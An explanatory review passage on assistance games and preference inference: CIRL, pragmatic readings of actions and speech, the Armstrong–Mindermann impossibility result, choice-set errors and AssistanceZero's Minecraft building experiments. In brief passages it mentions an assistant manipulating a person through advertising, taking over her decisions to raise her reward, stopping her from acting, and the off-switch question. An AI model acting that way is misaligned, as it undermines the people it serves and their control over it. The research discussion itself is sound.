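In the paper's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so an assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A reward learner can't plan this way. It can either wait for her answer before it starts or guess the filling, and if all three are equally likely, it will guess wrong two times out of three.

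An assistant can also leave out questions that will probably never matter. A household robot that is only trying to learn Alice's reward function has reason to ask when she likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens landed, because all her answers would be informative about θ. An assistant considers what it is likely to do, so it asks about dinner and leaves the other questions until they become relevant.

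Finally, an assistant can learn from what Alice does and help her with the same task. If it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie while it is loading the dishwasher, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner could watch her bake one pie and help with the next, but it couldn't start helping halfway through the first.

All of these advantages come from mixing learning with action. If all communication has to finish before the assistant does anything else, assistance and reward learning are equivalent. The comparison is between ideal systems that make the best possible decisions, and it doesn't cover how to build them. Nor is it evidence for or against training with human feedback, which developers could use to produce either kind of behaviour.

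### What the game is for

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. A researcher can specify a policy for the person, a policy for the assistant and a set of possible goals, then work out how well the person and the assistant do together. Hadfield-Menell did not think that building current AI systems as solutions to such games would, by itself, meaningfully reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

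He also called CIRL the simplest base case of an assistance game. It has one person, who knows θ exactly, and a world that both players can see. The situations he is ultimately concerned about involve many people, changing rewards and much more hidden information. He uses the term "assistance game" broadly enough to include inverse reward design and the off-switch game, which models whether a machine will let a person turn it off. Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* summarises his view that CIRL defines what it means for a person and an AI system to be rational together, given how little of the person's preferences the system can observe.

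*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on a 2019 assistance-game paper by its first author, argues that assistance games were too hard to apply to large AI systems and not very fruitful as theory either. By 2022, the default was RLHF, in which no person acts alongside the system.

The criticism about practice is largely fair for that period, though *AssistanceZero* (2025) has since proposed a way to solve larger games. The criticism of the theory is less convincing, because designers can use the result about expert demonstrations without solving a large game. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, experienced users will probably choose demonstrations that teach quickly over ones that earn the most reward. A system that assumes otherwise has the wrong model of the human. A better model would interpret actions pragmatically, as chosen partly to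 inform the observer.

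## Literal and pragmatic readings of what a person does or says

An assistant that reads a person's action pragmatically assumes the person chose it partly to inform the assistant, while one that reads it literally assumes the person ignored its effect on anyone watching. In both cases, what the assistant can learn from the action depends on what else the person could have done.

With β = 1, the margarine purchase raised the probability of "price" from 0.50 to 0.86, assuming butter was also on the shelf. If the butter had sold out, the only alternative was to buy nothing. If buying nothing is worth 0, a taste shopper takes the margarine with probability 0.73 and a price shopper with probability 0.88, so the same purchase raises the probability of "price" only to 0.55.

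### Behaviour as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this reasoning to almost anything a person does around a robot. The designer has to supply two things. One is the choice set C, the options the person had. The other is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The translation is necessary because the reward function scores what the robot does, and has no score for a sentence or a shove. The person then follows the usual noisily rational rule:

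P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(ψ(c′); θ))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for several possible routes, R is their average reward. Bayes' rule turns the formula into a belief about θ, as before. For a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it, the main cases are:

| What the person does | What else she could have done | What the options stand for | What the robot infers |
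|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Pick the other | The two routes | The chosen route is probably better than the other |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | The routes themselves | Her route is probably better than most others |
| Pushes the robot sideways | Push it in another way | The planned route, bent smoothly through the new position | This bend is probably better than other bends |
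| Switches the robot off | Leave it alone | Stopping here, or carrying on | Stopping is probably better |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Give another instruction | A random route among those that fit the words | Routes that fit are probably better, on average, than those that fit other instructions |
| Scolds the robot | Praise it | For scolding, the route she expected; for praise, the route it took | The expected route was probably better |

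Some kinds of behaviour are more informative than others because the person is choosing from a different set of options. If she is asked to compare two routes that both reach the target, her answer cannot show whether reaching the target matters. A demonstration can show this, because she could have demonstrated a route that never reached it.

The row on scolding departs from the obvious reading, in which praise is worth +1 and scolding −1. Jeon and colleagues chose the grounding to fit studies in which people rewarded and punished performance relative to their expectations. They also treat the state of a room as a choice. If a carpet lies across the shortest path and nobody has walked on it, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should avoid it too.

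If the pieces of evidence are independent once θ is fixed, the robot can multiply their probabilities. It can also choose which kind of evidence to request. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations worked best while the robot knew little, and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning. The person's choice of which kind to give is also evidence. Someone who switches the robot off when she could have nudged it probably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

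The main weakness is that the robot usually has to guess the choice set. In a comparison the options are given, but nobody lists the routes a demonstrator considered or the sentences a speaker rejected. A wrong guess can distort the inference as badly as the missing butter did.

The options a person rejected matter when interpreting her instructions. Read literally, "do not go into the water" allows a robot to stand still or take any dry route. A pragmatic reading also considers that the person would have told the robot to stay put if she had wanted that.

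### How hearers work out what speakers mean

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this kind of inference in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He starts from the Cooperative Principle, that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He then adds more specific maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

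Davies (2000) illustrates the account with an exchange about milk. One person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies that he is going to the supermarket in five minutes. Taken literally, the reply doesn't answer the question. But the hearer has no reason to think the speaker has stopped cooperating, so she looks for a belief that would make his remark relevant. It would be relevant if he thought the milk had run out and planned to buy some. He can see that she will work this out, and he does nothing to stop her, so she concludes that this is what he meant.

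Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradicting himself, for instance by adding that there is still a pint at the back of the fridge. The same reasoning lets a hearer treat a question as a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes this as a ubiquitous feature of language that Grice was the first to note.

Grice's account depends on the speaker and hearer sharing a purpose. In an assistance game they do, because both players earn the same reward. But Grice's steps don't determine how confident the hearer should be, or which belief to choose when several would make the remark relevant.

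### The rational speech act model

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) expressed part of this account mathematically. Their model, now known as the rational speech act model, has three layers: a literal listener, a speaker who anticipates that listener, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker.

Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick one of them and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

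The literal listener picks at random among the objects that fit the word. Given "blue", it picks the blue square or the blue circle with probability one half each, and given "square", it does the same with the blue square and the green square. "Circle" fits only the blue circle, and "green" fits only the green square.

The speaker prefers words that are likely to lead the literal listener to pick the right object. In the simplest version, the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to its probability of success. For the blue circle, "circle" succeeds with probability 1 and "blue" with probability 1/2, so the speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time.

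| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this table. On hearing "blue", with all three objects equally likely beforehand, the listener compares 1/2 for the blue square with 1/3 for the blue circle and rescales to get 0.6 and 0.4. Although "blue" fits both objects equally well, the listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available.

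A more reliable speaker makes the inference stronger. If the speaker raises each success probability to the fifth power before rescaling, "blue" means the blue square with probability 0.94. The prior also affects the inference. If the blue circle stands out enough to have a prior of 1/2, and the other objects have 1/4 each, "blue" from the original speaker means the blue circle with probability 0.57.

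Frank and Goodman compared the model with the judgments of 745 people recruited online. One group took the speaker's part, another took the listener's, and a third judged how salient the objects were. The model's predictions fitted the data closely. This is good evidence about one-word descriptions of visible objects, but that situation is much simpler than a request for a cake, where nobody can list all the possible meanings and alternatives.

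Jeon and colleagues say their treatment of instructions is equivalent to this model. The random choice among routes that fit the words corresponds to the literal listener, and the person's choice of instruction corresponds to the speaker. A robot that reasons about both will not respond to "do not go into the water" by standing still.

### The same reasoning applied to actions

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to the assistance game. The person is the speaker and the assistant is the listener, but the person communicates through actions instead of words. Unlike words in a reference game, these actions also advance the task, so the person teaches only as much as helps the team.

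A person's best action depends on how the assistant will read it, and the right reading depends on what people with different goals would have done. Frank and Goodman cut this circular reasoning off after three layers. Fisac and colleagues instead look for choices and readings that are consistent with each other, which they call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. They compute it backwards from the last step of the task and assume that the person can work out what the assistant currently believes.

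In one example, a person wants soup, but her kitchen robot initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. In the second turn she waits. A literal robot fails to infer from this that she wants soup. Given the same behavior, a pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have used that turn for the spinach, so it switches to soup.

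With four possible recipes and no initial hint, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each team would cook the right meal:

| Person's rationality | Person ignores the robot's learning, robot reads literally | Person teaches, robot reads pragmatically |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

This comparison changes the person and the robot together, so it can't show which change caused the improvement. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied them separately in a similar cooking game. When the simulated person taught, the team made the right recipe in 94% of runs if she was perfectly rational and 91% if she was noisy, averaged over four differently trained robots. When she didn't teach, the figures were 70% and 41%.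 The robot's training mattered much less. Three of the four robots averaged about 76% and the fourth 66%, and one of those three was trained for a person who did not teach.

Malik and colleagues also reduced the computation needed to solve these games. The coordinator in the original method searches through every possible rule for the person. But the person knows θ, so once the algorithm has fixed how the robot will respond to each action, it can compute her best action directly. With three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four, the original method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six in about 0.3 seconds.

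A pilot study with 12 people tested whether the benefits carry over to real users. The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not. Across all tasks, the pragmatic "student" was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes but no better with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many reported behaving much the same way with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients that would rule out wrong recipes quickly. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

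### Two shapes and four blocks

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) uses a small building task to show how a literal assistant can leave a person with no way to get what she wants. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks and have already stacked two. The person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1.

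| Person's block | Robot's block | Score if she wants wide | Score if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape, and suppose that she does. A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. Somebody building the wide shape alone must place her block at the side. Somebody building the tall shape alone could start with either block, so she would choose the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape is therefore

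b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

More confidence in the person's competence cannot raise this value, because it already assumes that she never makes a mistake. The robot places its own block at the side only if its belief in the wide shape is above one half, which requires b to be above 1/3.

If b is 0.2, the ceiling is 1/3, and if she puts her block at the side, the robot adds one on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side. Either choice produces the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible in the short term because she can't correct it with her one block.

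A pragmatic robot imagines a person who is dealing with a literal robot and knows that it occasionally slips. Let the imagined literal robot have a rationality of 1. With b at 0.2, it would answer a side block with another side block with probability 0.34, and a top block with another top block with probability 0.12. The person's expected scores are:

| | She places at the side | She places on top |
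|---|---|---|
| She wants wide | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 |
| She wants tall | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place her block on top, because doing so leaves the literal robot in no doubt and makes a slip less likely. A perfectly rational person therefore places her block at the side only if she wants the wide shape. When the pragmatic robot sees a side block, it can be certain that she wants the wide shape, for any b above zero. It adds another block at the side and completes the shape.

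The result depends on how rational the robot assumes she is. If it assumes her β is 1, a side block raises its belief in the wide shape only from 0.2 to 0.31, and it still builds the tall one. If it assumes her β is 10, the belief reaches 0.95. The result also depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If it never made any, a person who wanted the tall shape would get it with either block, so her choice would give no evidence of which shape she wanted. When b is below 1/3, the rationality the person needs grows exponentially as the imagined robot approaches perfection.

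Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal for the whole game if the game is action-separable, meaning that no two goals share a best action and the person loses no reward by signalling a goal. The paperclips game fails the second condition because teaching slightly reduces the person's reward. When both conditions hold, the calculation takes about as much computation as planning with the goal already known. The results come from proofs and computed examples, with no human subjects.

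### When the person isn't teaching

A side block placed by someone who happened to start at the side looks exactly like one placed as a signal. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to read a teacher literally or to read someone who isn't teaching as if they were.

Their answer holds for every game in which the two players share a payoff. A teaching person with a pragmatic robot does best, followed by a teaching person with a literal robot, a non-teaching person with a literal robot, and a non-teaching person with a pragmatic robot. Neighbouring pairs in this ranking can tie.

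The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a person who teaches, so swapping in a literal robot can't help. When the robot is literal, teaching is by definition at least as good as not teaching. The literal robot is the best response to a person who doesn't teach, so swapping in a pragmatic robot can't help.

The block example shows the ranking in numbers. Suppose b is 0.2, this is also the true share of people who want the wide shape, and nobody makes mistakes. The team then builds the right shape this often:

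| | Person teaches | Person doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right for 80% of people. The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants the tall shape starts at the side without meaning anything by it. The pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people teach.

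Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group only earned points. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would see the demonstration and that the learner's points would add to their bonus.

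As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot identified the reward significantly less often when people weren't teaching than the literal robot did when they were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when people were teaching, although that difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better in simulations where teachers followed its model exactly.

Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. Simulating that mixture of people lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot. That drop was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

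A more accurate model of the teachers didn't help the pragmatic robot. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring why they do it. Sometimes the model gets better at predicting behaviour that reveals little about the goal, and this can blur the differences that do reveal it. They suggest making robots easier to teach, perhaps by keeping them simple, instead of making them read more into what people do. In the runs by Malik and colleagues, teaching helped more than the robot's training did, which fits that advice.

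Lazarski and Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more strongly to what people do, whether or not the model of the person is accurate. This gives people more control over the outcome and counteracts the overconfidence of literal robots. They change the standard from accuracy to control, and the block example supports them by that standard, because a person who knows how the pragmatic robot reads her blocks can get either shape, which she can't do with the literal robot.

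Control is most useful to a person who can see how the robot interpreted her action and adjust the next one. The participants in the grid study gave demonstrations to a learner they never saw act, so the study did not test that case. When a person takes a single irreversible action and may not be teaching, a robot that interprets the action literally remains the safer choice. Lazarski and Fisac offer no human data that would overturn this conclusion.

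### Completing spoken instructions

People can follow each other's vague requests without reasoning about what each thinks the other is thinking. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to an assistant called CLIPS in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS models the person as making one plan for both of them, carrying out her own part and sometimes mentioning a piece of the assistant's part aloud.

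CLIPS starts with a list of possible goals, computes a joint plan for each, and estimates how well each plan explains what the person has done and said. To interpret speech, it turns the next few important actions in the plan into short commands, then uses a language model to estimate how likely someone giving those commands would be to use the words the person used. It combines the evidence from words and actions using Bayes' rule to get a probability for each goal. The assistant then takes the action with the lowest expected cost under those probabilities.

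The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the person's plan. If it did, it might conclude from its own idleness that the plan didn't require its help. CLIPS therefore updates its belief based on the person's actions and words, and treats its own actions as interventions from outside the plan.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 grid puzzles, in which coloured keys open doors that lead to gems, and on 25 tasks in a simulated household. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key when three are available, and CLIPS picks the one on the way to the gem she seems to be heading for. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS brings both. In a household task, she puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and CLIPS has to infer that she wants three of each.

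The comparison systems used only her words, only her actions, or a literal reading of the command. The table gives the average probability that each system put on the true goal, and the share of its chosen help that was correct:

| | Puzzles: true goal | Puzzles: correct help | Household: true goal | Household: correct help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
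| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal reading | – | 65% | – | 64% |

No system could reach a probability of 1 on every goal, because some problems left several goals possible. CLIPS could still be useful in those cases. When the person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems she might want. Reaching the goal in the puzzles took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps with the other systems.

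One hundred people also judged 15 puzzles each. Their average judgments correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for the choice of help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, an early language model that accepts images. It assigned a probability of 0.29 to the true goal, but it was given only the final frame of each animation and no worked examples, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

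The researchers wrote the problems themselves, and a simulated person acted alongside the assistant. The puzzles had four possible goals and the household tasks had between six and twelve, few enough for CLIPS to check them all. To handle open-ended requests, it would first need a way to propose likely goals. CLIPS cannot ask questions, so when a request fits two keys equally well and no single action suits both, it has to pick one.

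## Models of the human and the assistants trained on them

The assistants described so far mostly interpret behaviour through a model of the human that a designer wrote by hand. An alternative is to learn that model from behaviour too. With enough observations, the assistant might learn both what people want and how well they pursue it.

### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone can't reveal both her preferences and how she acts on them. They represent her preferences as a reward function R, and her skill, habits and biases as a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only her policy π, and any pair with p(R) = π fits what the observer sees. The proof assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching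 her for longer would add nothing.

Suppose a shopper always buys margarine for baking and butter for toast. At least five pairs fit:

| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Cheap cakes and tasty toast | Picks whatever serves this best |
| Expensive cakes and bland toast | Picks whatever serves this worst |
| Nothing | Buys margarine for baking and butter for toast out of habit |
| To make exactly these purchases, for their own sake | Picks whatever has the highest immediate reward |
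| To avoid exactly these purchases | Picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward |

All five predict every purchase she will ever make. An assistant that accepts the second row, however, will work against her.

A reversed pair like the one in the second row always exists, because reversing both the shopper's goal and the way she pursues it leaves her behaviour unchanged. In the Boltzmann rule for a single purchase, β · Q stays the same if both β and Q change sign. A taste shopper with a β of 1 therefore buys margarine with the same probability, 0.12, as a shopper with the opposite tastes and a β of −1. The earlier calculations left out this second shopper because they assumed that β was positive, which cannot be established from any record of purchases.

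Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. If people always act optimally, watching them in enough different environments removes every ambiguity that matters, but when their rationality is unknown, more environments don't necessarily help. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

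Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description.

Suppose the shortest program for the shopper's policy takes 1,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The habit pair is close to this minimum because it is just the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the goal. The pairs in the last two rows of the table are only slightly longer. A realistic account of a person also has to specify how far each of her biases pulls her from her goal. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

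A preference for simplicity therefore favours the habit pair over a realistic one. It also can't distinguish a realistic pair from its reverse, since their descriptions differ by little more than two minus signs.

The result about reversed pairs has a short proof. The claim that realistic pairs are complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that the same person's answers can change with the order of the questions.

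They also consider several possible solutions. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the correct pair could be a single symbol, but designing that language would require knowing the correct pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the degenerate pairs in the table, but it probably allows mixtures, such as a shopper who acts from habit in some situations and for the sake of the purchase in others.

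Looking inside the person's head is more promising. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. If we could read the procedure she used to decide, we could tell which explanation is right. But we would need to know what each part of the procedure stands for, which is much harder to work out in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

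People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, that they could not have learned from observation alone. An assistant needs such assumptions too. Noisy rationality with a positive β is one, but it is too strong because it treats systematic biases as random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

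A wrong assumption about the human can also hide manipulation. If a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product, the system may infer that she likes it. A correct reward function doesn't remove the danger, because an assistant that maximises the reward of someone who isn't fully rational can increase that reward by taking over her decisions.

### Options the person never had

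An assistant that models a person's rationality correctly can still be wrong about which options she was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the plain pack, which is cheaper and contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

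Suppose an ordinary shopper values the plain pack at 2 and the flashy one at 1, and a lover of packaging has the opposite values. A shopper sees only the flashy pack and takes it. If the robot assumes she chose between both packs, then with β = 1 and equal priors it raises its probability that she loves packaging from 0.50 to 0.73. The probability should stay at 0.50, because taking the only pack she saw is no evidence of which one she prefers.

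Freedman and colleagues tested different ways a robot can be wrong about a person's options, using simulated grids containing lava. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
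| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows show opposite effects because, if the person would make the same choice from a short list or a long one, mistaking the short list for the long one has exactly the opposite effect to mistaking the long one for the short one. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. The median regret was zero in every row, so the high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret.

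In one such case, the person could demonstrate only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options included shorter routes with less lava and none worse than hers, so it concluded that she wanted a long route through lava, when she actually wanted a short one that avoided it.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because that makes this last kind of mistake less likely. But the peanut robot had assumed a larger set than the shopper had, and it also learned the opposite of the truth. A large set is safer only if the person really had some of the worse options in it. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that a robot could ask the person which options she had. Their experiments used simulated people, mostly with randomly chosen options, so the averages don't measure how often real assistants would make each mistake.

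### Ten to the power of 400 houses

*AssistanceZero*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, learns part of its human model from recordings of real people. The setting is a building game based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. They work in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point for each action that brings the building a step closer to the blueprint and lose one for each action that takes it a step further away. The goal could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas CLIPS had at most twelve goals to check.

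With the human model fixed, the game becomes a POMDP for the assistant alone. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. With its help, the simulated person placed or broke 203 blocks on average, compared with 200 when working alone.

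PPO had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, using only the score. The score was noisy because it included points from the person's actions and because even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that touching blocks loses points. If there is a 40% chance that the house has a block in some position, placing one there has an expected reward of −0.2, while waiting scores 0.

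Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, along with extra training on which blocks to place, raised the share of the house it built to 7%. But that reward no longer matches the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could lead the assistant to stop the person from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because the rules of chess fix the result of every move. In the building game, the next state also depends on the person, and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore adds two outputs to the two in AlphaZero's network:

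| Output | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The assistant's best next action | The action the search favoured |
| Value | Total reward from here on | The reward the players went on to earn |
| Goal | The block type at each position | The actual house |
| Human action | The person's next action | What the simulated person did |

To choose an action, the algorithm runs 100 short simulations from the current state. At each step, it picks an assistant action, favouring those that scored well in earlier simulations, rank high in the policy output or have rarely been tried. It then draws the person's action from the human-action output and works out the resulting state. It scores the step by averaging the reward over the block types that are possible according to the goal output. When a simulation reaches a state the algorithm hasn't examined before, it adds the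 value output's estimate of the remaining reward and uses the total to update its estimates of the actions that led there. After the simulations, it chooses an action, favouring those it tried most often.

Even when a block is wrong, the output that predicts the goal is trained on the whole house, whereas PPO's only training signal is the lost point. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person's actions fell from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the search mainly helped to train the network.

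The game also suits this method because its score counts each block separately, so the assistant can calculate the expected reward of placing a block from the probabilities for that position alone. The ingredients in a cake order can't be valued separately, because the value of the flour depends on whether there are eggs.

### Eight models of a builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained to maximize reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, and the PPO model approximated the noisily rational choice rule. Three imitated real people, using data from 18 sessions in which five people built houses. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. One imitation model was trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both. The last three models added planning to each of these with a method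 called piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward, starting from those to which the imitation model assigns high probability.

The table shows both reward-based models and the versions of the other models that used all 18 sessions. Prediction error is the average negative log probability that a model assigned to what people did when building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
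|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted them poorly. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and left the simulated builder far behind real ones. Adding planning corrected this with little loss of accuracy. The researchers had to tune the balance between reward and imitation, since too much weight on reward made the builder faster than people and too much on imitation made it slower.

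An assistant was trained with each of the eight human models, then tested with all eight. The models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-based models produced the worst. This is evidence against using noisy rationality as the default human model, at least for tasks with many steps.

The experiment doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the researchers had assigned each builder a house and so knew the builder's goal. The imitation models could use that information to learn how people behave when they want a particular house. Someone recording ordinary shoppers would have no record of what each shopper wanted.

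### What the assistant achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training followed the standard stages for language models. The pretrained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict what the person would do next. The fine-tuned assistant then learned to imitate the human helper. The main comparison used a simulated person who combined imitation with planning.

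| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned to imitate a helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero saved the person about 65 actions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps with a simulated person. But collecting millions of steps of expert help would be expensive, so learning from simulated practice is an advantage if the human model is good enough.

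In a study with 16 people, each participant built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

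Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Every participant had a complete blueprint to follow, so the study doesn't cover people who decide what they want as they build.

The study also leaves open whether assistance games beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't run the full RLHF procedure. In RLHF, raters usually compare single responses, and the researchers argue that single moves in the game are hard to judge. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement, and a rater can't easily tell whether a step left is better than a step up. The researchers note that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models, but that doesn't show it would in this game.

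### Learning without a human model

In the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant needs no model of the person because it learns from the rewards it sees. The pair is guaranteed about 63% of the value of the best fixed pair of policies. That best pair is hard to find because there are so many candidates. With ten possible preferences, four human actions and five assistant actions, there are 4¹⁰ × 5⁴, or about 655 million. The person's algorithm avoids checking them all by searching only over the assistant's responses to each action, since these determine the person's best action for each preference. Adding responses has diminishing returns, because a new response helps only with preferences that the others serve badly. Efficient algorithms for problems of this kind can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value.

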